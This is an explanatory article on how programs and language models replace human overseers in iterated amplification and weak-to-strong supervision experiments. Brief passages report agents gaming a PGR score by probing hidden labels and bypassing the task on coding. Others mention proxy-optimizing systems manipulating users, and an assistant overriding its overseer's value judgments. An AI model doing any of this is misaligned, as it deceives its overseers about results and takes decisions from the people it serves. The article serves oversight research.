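# Programs and language models in place of human overseers in amplification experiments

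## What does the human do in iterated amplification, and why do experimenters replace them?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too large or too complicated for a person to judge. A person splits each task into smaller parts, copies of the AI system work on the parts, and the person combines the results. The system then trains on the combined result until it can produce such results directly. Repeating the cycle should let the system do harder and harder tasks while a person still decides what counts as doing them well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described the method and reported the first machine-learning experiments on it, which were run at the AI company OpenAI. In those experiments a short program did the person's job, and most later experiments have also replaced the person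 with a program or a model.

Iterated amplification addresses a shortage of training signals, the measures a machine-learning system needs of how well it is doing. A computer can calculate such a measure for the board game Go, and people can supply one for labelling photographs. Neither approach works well for economic policy or the security of a large computer network, because one person cannot take in enough to judge a proposal and the real outcome may not be known for years. Developers can use a proxy such as reported user satisfaction, but a system that optimizes strongly for that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

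### One round, and then many

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the system in training X. Here H is the overseer and X the assistant. The overseer working together with several copies of the assistant forms a composite system, written $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. One round goes like this:

1. The overseer receives a question Q and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. The overseer reads the subanswer and writes another subquestion, and so on for a fixed number of turns.
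3. The overseer writes a final answer A in light of all the subanswers.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), learning to give A when it receives Q alone.

Steps 1 to 3 are amplification. Step 4 is distillation, which compresses a slow process with many calls to the assistant into a single fast call.

At the start X answers at random, so its subanswers are useless and the overseer can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. The overseer can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers too. With each round the range of questions they can answer widens because X gives better help, while the overseer's own ability stays the same.

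Distillation saves the overseer from working through the whole tree of questions. If every question splits into two for ten levels, the tree contains 2,047 questions, 1,024 of them at the bottom. With distillation, the overseer sees only one question and two subanswers at a time, because X has already been trained to answer questions from the levels below. If all goes well, X approximates the answers a huge team of copies of the overseer would give. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, warn that this may fail because no general method compresses an exponentially large tree of calls into one call, and a small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single step, however carefully someone splits up the training problems.

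### Comparing two transit systems

The 2018 paper's appendix uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit. An AI system could be trained to imitate people's judgments, but those may be far from the best. Training it to predict how transit systems turn out would mean waiting ten years for each new data point.

In iterated amplification, the overseer asks the assistant which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Each of these questions splits into smaller ones. The question about cost includes construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to trade money now against money later. The last of these raises questions about interest rates, the return on other uses of the funds, and how much the people paying care about the future for its own sake.

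Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers help at all, even if the human splits the question inefficiently. An assistant that has seen the subanswers will then do a bit better than one that has not, and that improvement is enough to train on.

### The overseer's four jobs

The human overseer does four different things, only one of which is dividing up the work. A stand-in may be good at one of them and very bad at another.

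The overseer answers the smallest questions. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the research, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, gives the example of deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. All later answers build on these, because they are the only ones available before the assistant has learned anything.

The overseer also chooses the subquestions. To defend a network, a person might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. Evans and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people can always find such a split. They also doubt that people's ordinary problem-solving would give the most useful splits, so researchers might have to work out what good splits look like and train experts to produce them.

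The overseer then combines the subanswers. Some of them will be wrong, particularly early in training, and the overseer has to decide what to do with those.

The overseer also supplies the value judgments that make one answer better than another. These are easy to miss because the overseer makes them while choosing subquestions and combining the answers, not in a separate step. Suppose one transit design costs 100 million more to build than another and saves 10 million a year in maintenance for fifteen years. An overseer who discounts future money at 3 percent a year values those savings at about 119 million today and picks the expensive design. An overseer who discounts at 8 percent values them at about 86 million and picks the cheap one. Both read the same subanswers and did the arithmetic correctly. Better facts about interest rates might close part of the gap, but some of it would reflect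 how much each overseer cares about the future. An assistant trained under one of them would learn to give different advice from an assistant trained under the other.

Nothing outside the loop corrects for this. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an early outline of the scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that improved by searching ahead from its own best guesses and then learning to predict what the search would choose. The two are closely similar, but the rules of Go determine who won, so a bad search procedure would lose games and the losses would show up in training. Iterated amplification has no such score. Christiano and colleagues write that a human must take part because the objective is implicit in how the human coordinates the copies of X. They add that if an outside measure of quality existed, an AI system could search for whatever best predicted that measure,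 with no person to propose subquestions.

The choice of overseer matters a good deal. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers the limiting case of amplification, a huge tree of people consulting one another, and concludes that its safety probably depends heavily on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow.

### Three kinds of stand-in

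A stand-in overseer is anything other than a person that does this work in an experiment. Researchers have used three kinds.

One replacement for the human is a hand-written program, also called a decomposition oracle, which correctly splits any question in its task into subquestions. Christiano and colleagues wrote one for each of their five algorithmic puzzles.

Another substitute for the human overseer is a network trained to imitate the overseer, which Christiano and colleagues call the human predictor, H'. They record every subquestion and final answer the overseer produces and train H' to predict them. H' then produces most of the data used to train X in the overseer's place. Because X keeps changing, H' receives kinds of subanswers it has not seen before, so the real overseer has to keep supplying new examples throughout training. In the 2018 experiments, H' imitated the hand-written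 program that had already replaced the human overseer.

The third is a general language model that takes the human's role after receiving instructions or a few worked examples. In *factored cognition*, a report from the open research group EleutherAI, OpenAI's GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions. In response to one prompt, it listed the function values it needed first. Another prompt supplied those values, and GPT-3 gave a result. GPT-3 thus chose the subquestions and combined the answers, but the experiment covered only amplification and did not train an assistant on the results.

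| Stand-in | Answers small questions | Chooses subquestions | Combines subanswers | Supplies value judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | Yes, by looking up the data | Yes, where someone can write the rule | Yes, by the same rule | No; its author settled the goal beforehand |
| Human predictor (H') | Yes, as far as it has learned the overseer's answers | Yes, by imitation | Yes, by imitation | Only those present in the recorded decisions |
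| Language model | Yes, with errors | Yes, with errors | Yes, with errors | Yes, but from its training and its prompt, and they may match no particular person's |

The three differ most in the last column. A program that finds the shortest path through a graph contains no judgment about whether short paths are good, and it doesn't need one to work. But a language model asked to compare transit designs will give some relative weight to present and future costs, whether or not anyone chose that weighting.

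An experiment can also replace the overseer in one job and keep people in another, so calling it "with humans" or "without humans" leaves out which job the people do. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) presents its method as a version of iterated amplification with "a fixed decomposition". A set rule cuts the book into pieces, and a model summarizes the pieces and then the summaries. People decide what makes a good summary by giving feedback on the results, but they don't have to think of subquestions.

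### Why researchers leave the person out

OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2018 announcement that using an actual human as the training signal "introduces complications", and that it had not yet done so but planned to. The announcement does not list the complications, but most are easy to guess, and other researchers have since named some of them.

The obvious reason to replace the human is the time the job would take. In the 2018 experiments, the program answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, even after the researchers had introduced H', a model trained to imitate the program, to reduce the number. A person spending one minute on each query would need 100 to 400 hours to train one assistant on one task. Researchers rarely get a training run right the first time, so the actual total would be several times that.

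Replacing people with models makes experiments faster as well as cheaper. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied methods related to amplification, including debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They used language models as the judges "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". Their experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, under several protocols and with judges of different strength, and took about 5 million model calls. Only some of those calls were judgments, but using people for even that fraction would have forced a much smaller study. Kenton and colleagues list a comparison with human judges as future work.

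Stand-ins also make a run repeatable. A program applies the same splitting rule every time, so if a researcher changes the network and accuracy falls, the overseer did not cause the drop. People get tired, disagree with one another and improve with practice, and any of these could be mistaken for an effect of the training method. A language model's answers can also vary between runs, but a researcher can at least keep the model and prompt fixed.

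The remaining reason for using stand-ins is that they suit tasks with known right answers. OpenAI's announcement describes its puzzles as having direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". The researchers could hide these solutions from the assistant, train it, and then use them to mark its work. Kenton and colleagues similarly used fixed correct labels where a fuller test would have had a group of experts. Nobody can mark an assistant's verdict on a transit system this way. But when an answer is right or wrong no matter who asks, the overseer has no value judgments to make, so a task that is easy to mark usually leaves out one of the overseer's four jobs.

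Replacing the human was still reasonable. In 2018 nobody knew whether a network could learn stably from a target that shifts as the network improves, and it was sensible to test this with an overseer that makes no mistakes. Evans and colleagues likewise recommended that work on school mathematics start with decompositions generated by an algorithm and add human ones later. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments provide no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

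### A research convenience or the actual overseer

Some researchers replace the human overseer with a model because they want a model in that role permanently. Their experiments can look identical to ones that use a language model as a cheaper substitute for a person, but the two need different checks. Any difference between a substitute's behaviour and a person's makes the result a worse guide to what people would do. But when the model is the intended overseer, the experiment tests the model's own behaviour, and a difference from ordinary human performance might even be welcome.

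In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, H' reduced the resources the experiments needed, but it is also part of the method and would still be used with a real person as overseer, to spare that person most of the work. Hubinger notes that the model in training can also replace the human on a fixed share of the questions, or whenever it is confident, and that the procedure remains "effectively the same". That seems right only to the extent that the model accurately predicts the person's answers to those questions, and it can be wrong even when it is confident.

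*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) gives the model a larger role. It assumes that human task decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a stronger AI system to split a task into subtasks that a human-level AI can easily judge. This design intends the AI to do the splitting, so a person who did it would be substituting for the AI.

A model that replaces the human overseer may still have to meet a human standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which calls methods of this family "amplified oversight", defines the target as a signal as good as a human overseer could give after understanding all the reasons behind the system's output and reflecting on it without limit. No such person exists to compare against. Researchers who expect models to do the overseeing eventually, and so see little need for human trials now, would still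 have to show that the model's judgments come close to that standard.

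## How did the hand-written overseer of the 2018 experiments work?

Christiano and colleagues wrote five programs, each of which could split only one kind of puzzle, and trained a fresh assistant for each. The assistant, X, reads a whole set of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it. The overseer, H, never reads the whole context. H can learn about it only from X's answers and from primitive questions, which look up a single fact and always return the correct answer. H is like a person who must judge a hundred-page design document while seeing only a few lines at a time.

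### Five puzzles and their rules

The contexts start at size 8 and grow to size 64 during training. At full size, the shortest-path puzzle has 64 points joined by 128 one-way links.

| Puzzle | Question | Primitive questions | Splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of a permutation σ, for k from 2 to 63? | What is σ(x)? | Apply half of the k steps to x, then the same number to the result. If k is odd, look up one more step. |
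| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, in a list where each variable is a number or a function f of two earlier variables? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Look up the definition of x, evaluate the two variables in it, then look up f of their values. |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern with blanks? | What is f of this one string? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums. |
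| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group of points that contains x? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label? | Find a point on the way from x to the labelled point, then ask for the label of that point's group. |
| Shortest path | How many links is it from x to y? | What is a random neighbour of x? Does a link run from x to y? | Find the first point on the way to y, ask for the distance from there, and add 1. |

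The actual programs for union find and shortest path have more steps than the table shows.

Evans and colleagues point out that these rules split a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, as in dynamic programming. For example, a question about a 13th power leads only to questions about 6th powers and single steps. The 2018 overseer needed only one or a few rules per puzzle, whereas the subquestions in the transit example differ in kind and each needs its own way of splitting.

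### The 13th power of a permutation

A permutation sends every item in a set to some item in the same set, with no two items landing in the same place. Take a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 that moves them around a single loop:

$$1 \to 4 \to 6 \to 8 \to 2 \to 7 \to 5 \to 3 \to 1$$

Suppose the question is where 1 ends up after 13 applications of σ. Thirteen is two sixes and one left over, so H does three things:

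1. H sends X the question "What is $\sigma^6(1)$?" X answers 5.
2. H sends X the question "What is $\sigma^6(5)$?" X answers 2.
3. H looks up $\sigma(2)$ in the context and gets 7.

H returns 7. In symbols,

$$\sigma^{13}(1) = \sigma(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(1))) = \sigma(\sigma^6(5)) = \sigma(2) = 7.$$

The answer is easy to check. The loop has eight members, so 13 steps from 1 end in the same place as 5 steps, at 7.

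Without a trained X, H would have to split further. Each question about a 6th power becomes two questions about 3rd powers, and each 3rd power takes three lookups. That comes to $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ lookups, the same number as walking around the loop one step at a time. The halving rule saves lookups only because X has already learned 6th powers. For the 63rd power, the plain recursion needs 63 lookups, while H with a trained X still needs two questions and one lookup. Christiano and colleagues note that none of their five rules is efficient when a computer runs it directly as a recursive procedure.

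X therefore has to learn the powers in order. H can answer questions about squares and cubes with lookups alone, so X learns those first. Then X can help with powers from 4 to 7, and after that with 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63.

H has no way to notice a mistake in this puzzle. If X wrongly answers 3 to the first question, H then asks for $\sigma^6(3)$, gets 7, looks up $\sigma(7)$, and returns 5, which is wrong even though every step after the first was correct. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so one wrong subanswer always produces a wrong final answer unless a second mistake cancels it.

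### Four processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel so that H', the network that imitates the overseer, could take over most of the program's work:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records each one as a transcript containing the question, every subquestion and subanswer, and the final answer.
2. H' trains on these transcripts, learning to predict each subquestion and the final answer from what came before.
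3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs of questions and answers.

In the permutation example, the transcript would contain the question about the 13th power, the two questions about 6th powers with their answers 5 and 2, the lookup that gave 7, and the final answer 7. H' has to learn which question comes next at each point. That is easy here, partly because the researchers wrote exponents in binary, where 13 is 1101 and 6 is 110, so halving an exponent means dropping its last digit. They also gave H' a built-in ability to copy symbols from earlier in the transcript, so it can do most of its job by copying. X, however, has to get from 1 to 7 in a single pass over the context, with no intermediate steps.

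The researchers used an average of X's recent versions as the helper, rather than the newest version, so that the target X learns from would change more slowly. The average covered about 1,000 batches of training data. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable without slowing it much.

The experiments also increased the size of the puzzles gradually. The maximum size went up by one whenever X could predict at least 85 percent of the answers in its own training data. Those answers came from H' and X and could be wrong, so the schedule did not depend on anyone knowing which were right. A schedule that did would be useless for the tasks the method is meant for, where nobody knows the true answers.

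### How the shortest-path program checks X's answers

In the shortest-path puzzle H can catch some of X's mistakes, because it can look up whether a link exists. Evans and colleagues compare the program to a standard recursion for the shortest distance from s to t:

$$\text{min-dist}(s,t) = \min\{\text{min-dist}(s,x) + \text{dist}(x,t) \;:\; x \text{ adjacent to } t\}$$

This recursion computes the total distance through every point x next to the destination and keeps the smallest. The 2018 program starts from the other end of the path and compares at most two candidates at a time. It has one procedure for distances and another for first steps.

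To find the distance from x to y, H does the following:

1. Look up whether a link runs from x to y. If it does, return 1.
2. Otherwise, get from X the first point on the path from x to y, and call it z.
3. Look up whether a link runs from x to z. If it does not, return "?".
4. Get from X the distance from z to y, add 1, and return the result.

H returns the special symbol "?" whenever the subanswers are inconsistent or don't determine an answer. X trains on these answers too, but Christiano and colleagues leave them out when they measure whether X is ready for larger puzzles, because "?" is easy to predict and predicting it doesn't show that X understands the task.

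To find the first point on the path from x to y, H does this:

1. Get X's answer to the same question, and call it z.
2. Get a second candidate, w. H chooses at random between putting the question to X again and looking up a random neighbour of x.
3. Look up whether each candidate has a link from x. If neither does, return a random neighbour of x. If only one does, return that one.
4. If both do, get from X the distance from each candidate to y, and return the closer one.

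(The paper's last step has the distance from z, but z is one of the two candidates, so y seems to be what the researchers meant.)

In a small network, x links to a and b, a links to c, and both b and c link to y. The shortest path from x to y goes through b and has two links. If H needs the distance from x to y and X gives c as the first point after x, H looks up the link from x to c, finds none, and returns "?". If X gives a instead, the answer passes the check because x does link to a. X then correctly gives the distance from a to y as 2, so H returns 3, although the correct distance from x to y is 2.

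The procedure for first steps can correct this. When H looks for the first point, X offers a again, and the random neighbour may be b. Both have links from x, so X gives H their distances, 2 for a and 1 for b, and H returns b. X then trains on b as the answer. Once X has learned that answer, the procedure for distances returns 2.

The first-step procedure puts the same question to X, then tries to improve X's current guess by comparing it with one alternative. It does not really split the question into smaller ones, and a computer that ran it as a plain recursion would never finish because each call would ask the same question again. Each point has two outgoing links on average, so a single random neighbour is often the option that X missed.

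The checks are reliable but narrow. H can use a lookup to detect that a point is not a neighbour of x, but it has no way to detect a wrong distance. If X wrongly gives the distance from b to y as 4, H has nothing to compare the number with and may choose the worse route.

Christiano and colleagues wrote these checks into the program before training began. H runs every check on every question, and the lookups behind them are never wrong. H' only had to copy checks that appeared in every transcript. Neither H' nor X had to discover that a returned point might not be a neighbour, or that this was worth checking. Training therefore succeeded on this puzzle with an overseer that always checks the same things, and a different experiment would be needed to find out how training goes when the overseer sometimes skips a check.

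### How well it worked

The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trains directly on the true answers. Both methods trained on puzzles of increasing size, since supervised learning also needed this to learn in a reasonable time. The researchers tested both methods on questions that neither had trained on. A third of these were at size 8, a third were at size 64, and the rest were spread evenly between.

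Amplification solved all five puzzles and at worst needed modestly more training steps than supervised learning. It therefore met OpenAI's stated goal, which was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it. The result has no value for finding shortest paths, since efficient programs for that already exist, but it shows that a network can learn steadily from a target that shifts as the network improves.

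Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training answer, the system called H' and X between 3 and 10 times each. X then trained on each answer about 10 times before the system discarded it, so producing an answer took roughly as long as learning from it. The researchers avoided a longer wait by producing the answers on a second machine while X trained.

The largest difference was in how much outside help each method needed. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used far fewer calls to the program:

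| Puzzle | Calls to the program |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

X learned from far more than a few thousand examples. A training run had 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts, with 8 to 128 questions for each context. If X trained on each answer about 10 times, it saw between 4 million and 128 million different answers per run. H' and X made nearly all of them. The thousands of calls to the program were needed to teach H' the splitting rule.

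Christiano and colleagues expect this kind of saving on realistic tasks too, because splitting a question with help is easier than answering it without help. The argument seems right, but the size of the saving here depends on the overseer's rules being only a few lines long. The two puzzles with the longest programs, union find and shortest path, also needed the most calls, which suggests that more complicated overseers take more calls to imitate, though five puzzles is a small sample. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need much more data, and they mention that imitating the overseer might take a high-quality language model.

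For permutation powering, they also tracked accuracy at each level of difficulty. X was always less accurate than $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, the system of H' and X working together, because X was learning to imitate that system. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than X alone was at the level below, because it needs several correct lower-level answers to produce one correct answer.

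The lower levels have to be nearly perfect because errors compound. As a rough calculation, suppose X gets 99 percent of squares and cubes right, its mistakes are independent, and at every later level it copies the combined system exactly. Each question depends on two answers from the level below, so accuracy falls to 98 percent for powers from 4 to 7, then to 96, 92 and finally 85 percent for powers from 32 to 63. If X starts at 90 percent, it ends at about 19 percent. In the actual runs, the combined system quickly became almost perfect on squares and cubes, which it can answer without X's help, and the higher levels could build on those answers.

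The trained X answers in one step instead of applying the splitting rule, and Christiano and colleagues point out that it may have learned a completely different way of solving the puzzle. They count this as an advantage, since solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than dividing it up. But because X may use a different method, its success on the test questions is little evidence that it can solve puzzles outside the range of sizes it trained on, as the test used the same range.

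Some later models keep the recursion when they answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that solve each subproblem in a separate context with models that read one long record of all the steps. With enough data, the two did about equally well on problems like those in training, but on problems only modestly longer, the recursive models stayed accurate while the others failed. Neither kind matches the 2018 assistant, which writes out no steps, but the result is a reason not to assume that X would have coped with a permutation of 200 items. The source of the examples has also changed. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a smaller language model trained on recursive solutions supplied by a larger one.

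### What the experiments made easy

Several features of the set-up helped the method, and Christiano and colleagues are open about most of them.

Everything X learned rested on primitive answers, which came from lookups and were always correct. A person, by contrast, can misjudge whether a line in a log file looks suspicious. Such an error enters at the lowest level, where the calculation above suggests it does the most damage.

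The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was reasonably likely to come up in training. For permutation powering, they first picked one of the five levels at random and then a power within it, so each level supplied a fifth of the questions. If they had picked powers evenly from 2 to 63, squares and cubes would have made up only about 3 percent of the questions and the hardest level more than half, so X would have had little practice on the answers that all the others depend on. Designers can work out in advance which subquestions a fixed rule will produce, but the paper leaves them to guess when the overseer can ask anything.

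The overseer program always had a suitable split available and never misapplied its rule, so any wrong answer from H originated in X or in an unlucky random choice. The 2018 runs therefore don't show how many overseer mistakes the training can tolerate. Later runs of the same code tested this by adding mistakes on purpose.

X also learned by copying answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, the amplified overseer would instead score X's answers, and X would be trained to get high scores. This could be a harder test of the overseer, because training for high scores can push a model toward whatever the overseer wrongly rewards, whereas a model that copies answers picks up the overseer's mistakes in proportion to how often they occur.

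### A program for the person and a network for the program

The experiments used a program in place of the human overseer and, for most of the training, used the network H' in place of the program. Christiano and colleagues write that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", and that they leave open whether a network could learn messy real-world decompositions. The second question is easier to overlook because H' did learn successfully from the program's transcripts. But the program followed the same few lines of instructions every time. Learning to drop the last digit of a binary number and copy the previous answer does not show that a network can learn how an engineer decides what to ask about a transit system.

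The paper argues, by analogy with human organizations, that people could do the overseer's job. Teams often outperform individuals, and a person coordinating copies of X would have some advantages over a manager. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics or competing interests, since each trains only to solve the problem it receives. The analogy makes the assumption plausible for tasks that organizations already divide up well. It does not replace an experiment with human overseers, because members of a human team can usually talk to one another and read the same documents, while the overseer in these experiments saw only single facts and X's short answers.

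## What happens when a language model plays the overseer?

Language models have done each of the overseer's jobs, but usually in separate experiments. When researchers have a model split questions and combine the answers, they mostly don't train an assistant on the result. In other experiments, they do train an assistant on a model's judgments, but the model labels whole answers and doesn't split the questions. Unlike the 2018 programs, a model can also make mistakes at any of these steps.

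### Splitting and combining

EleutherAI first had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, a task that left no choice of subquestions. Ten worked examples in the prompt showed how to work from the innermost bracket outwards, one operation at a time. A comparison prompt gave ten examples with only the problem and the answer. In the second task, the one with nested functions, GPT-3 also had to choose the subquestions. Depth is the number of levels of nesting.

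| Depth | Arithmetic, in steps | Arithmetic, at once | Functions, split up | Functions, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting helped at every depth. The longer prompt does not explain the improvement, because padding the short version with blanks made GPT-3 slightly worse. But accuracy fell quickly with depth, especially on the functions, where each answer at depth 3 depends on seven evaluations and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong.

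The sample prompts that EleutherAI printed may account for some of the failures. In one, g(5) depends on f(6) and f(2), but the worked example contains requests for f(3) and f(7). Another gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with 44, the correct value. If the runs used prompts like these, the examples taught GPT-3 to request the wrong values and ignore the ones it received.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. It scored between 21 and 22.5 percent, with or without worked explanations. EleutherAI suggests that the data were messy and that the explanations skipped the hardest steps. No single procedure solves all of these problems either, so an overseer has to work out how to break each one down. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its failure is weak evidence of what current models can do.

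A later model did much better on ordinary questions. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Their main method comes close to one round of amplification, with the same model as overseer and assistant:

1. The model reads the question and lists subquestions, some of which refer to the answers of others.
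2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions that can already be answered. Each copy sees only its own subquestion.
3. The model puts the subanswers into the list, revises the remaining subquestions, and repeats step 2 until it has enough.
4. The model answers the original question from the collected subanswers.

The researchers tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. With isolated copies, the model got 81.8 percent right, against 79.7 percent when it saw worked examples and answered immediately. It got 85.6 percent when it split the question but answered everything in one continuous text, so keeping the copies apart lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The isolated method raised accuracy from 77 to 83 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, but lowered it from 88 to 85.7 percent on elementary science questions.

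Isolation did protect the copies that answered subquestions from misleading cues in the original question, such as a user's suggested answer, because those copies never saw the cues. When the researchers added such cues, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with isolated copies and by 16 points with one continuous text.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning before the model gave its final answer. The answer changed 33.6 percent of the time with isolated copies, compared with 9.6 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues consider this a good sign because it means the written reasoning affects the answer. An overseer must use its assistants' work to benefit from it, but will also pass on their mistakes unless it checks that work.

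People still did part of the splitting here. The researchers wrote 14 worked examples, edited some steps by hand, and added examples when they saw failures, such as subquestions that made no sense without the original question. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes a different approach, training Code-LLaMA, an open model, on examples from GPT-4 of how to break up a program so that a person or an AI supervisor can assess it more easily. The trained model's splits helped supervisors more than GPT-4's did.

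None of these studies ran the whole loop of amplification and distillation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) still describes the evidence for this family of methods as limited. In *Cogito v1 Preview*, the company Deep Cogito claims to train language models by "iterated distillation and amplification", in which a model spends more computation to reach a better solution and then learns to produce that solution directly. The process it describes has no separate overseer, so it is poor evidence about how well a model does the overseer's job.

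### A weak model as supervisor

The most developed work on models as judges drops the splitting altogether. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the supervisor is worse at the task than the system it trains. They expect people to be in that position with future AI systems, so they put a small model in the person's place:

1. A small model trains on correct answers to a task and becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, with some mistakes.
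2. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct answers, which gives an estimate of how well it could do. This is the strong ceiling.

The researchers then calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60 percent right, the student 70 percent and the ceiling model 80 percent, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1. PGR is relative to the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so a high value doesn't imply high accuracy. With a supervisor at 60 percent and a ceiling of 65 percent, a PGR of 0.9 means the student gets 64.5 percent right.

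This supervisor gets no help from the model it trains, unlike the overseer in amplification, and it performs worse than the student could. The design therefore measures how much a capable student can make up for a bad overseer.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
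| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Going through intermediate models, each labelling for the next larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the replies without the preferences added 10 to 20 points |

The last task had the worst results. It is also the closest to the overseer's job of supplying value judgments, since the correct answer is whatever human raters preferred. Burns and colleagues list the reason for the poor results as an open question. The preferences may be harder to learn, or less familiar to the student from its earlier training.

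The students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on that task and 15 points on the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct answers, which a real overseer would not have. With unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. This matters for iterated amplification because it involves many rounds of training.

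### Weak supervision in 2026

Later work also found that more labels from a weak supervisor can do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments on language models in which adding these labels eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable. Theorists have not settled why students beat their supervisors. Some explanations require that the student can represent more than its supervisor, others that its training is more strongly constrained, and others that training stops before it learns the supervisor's errors.

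In the mathematical analysis of *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the supervisor's errors help limit how accurately the student can learn the task. The student's advantage is that it also retains its knowledge of other tasks, which its specialized supervisor never learned. This is a more modest advantage than outperforming the supervisor on the supervisor's own task.

Changing the test data makes weak supervision harder as well. The experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) included photographs with severe artificial distortions. A method designed for such changes beat the weak supervisor in most cases and did better than plain training on the supervisor's labels.

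AI systems doing the research achieved the highest PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic announced the work in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which places it within research on overseeing systems smarter than people.

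The figure of 0.97 is somewhat inflated because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them select whatever happened to suit the test. They tried many random starting points and kept the best. They also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the coding task, some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.

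The ideas from the chat task had mixed results in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried a leading idea on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, and they had tried only a simple method.

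That idea also shows how some of these methods get their results. The idea is to treat each label from the weak model as a report that may be wrong, and to estimate how far to trust it from the weak model's confidence and the strong model's own view. Where the label looks unreliable, the strong model's view replaces it. This is sensible when the supervisor missed a correct answer. It would be a mistake for the transit overseer's choice between present and future costs, because an assistant that replaced the overseer's weighting with its own would be taking over the decision rather than correcting an error.

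For later work on automated alignment research, published in August 2026, Anthropic chose problems with public benchmarks, such as deception and resistance to jailbreaks. It contrasted these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight. One reason was that flawed human judgment can let an automated researcher's errors pass on such tasks.

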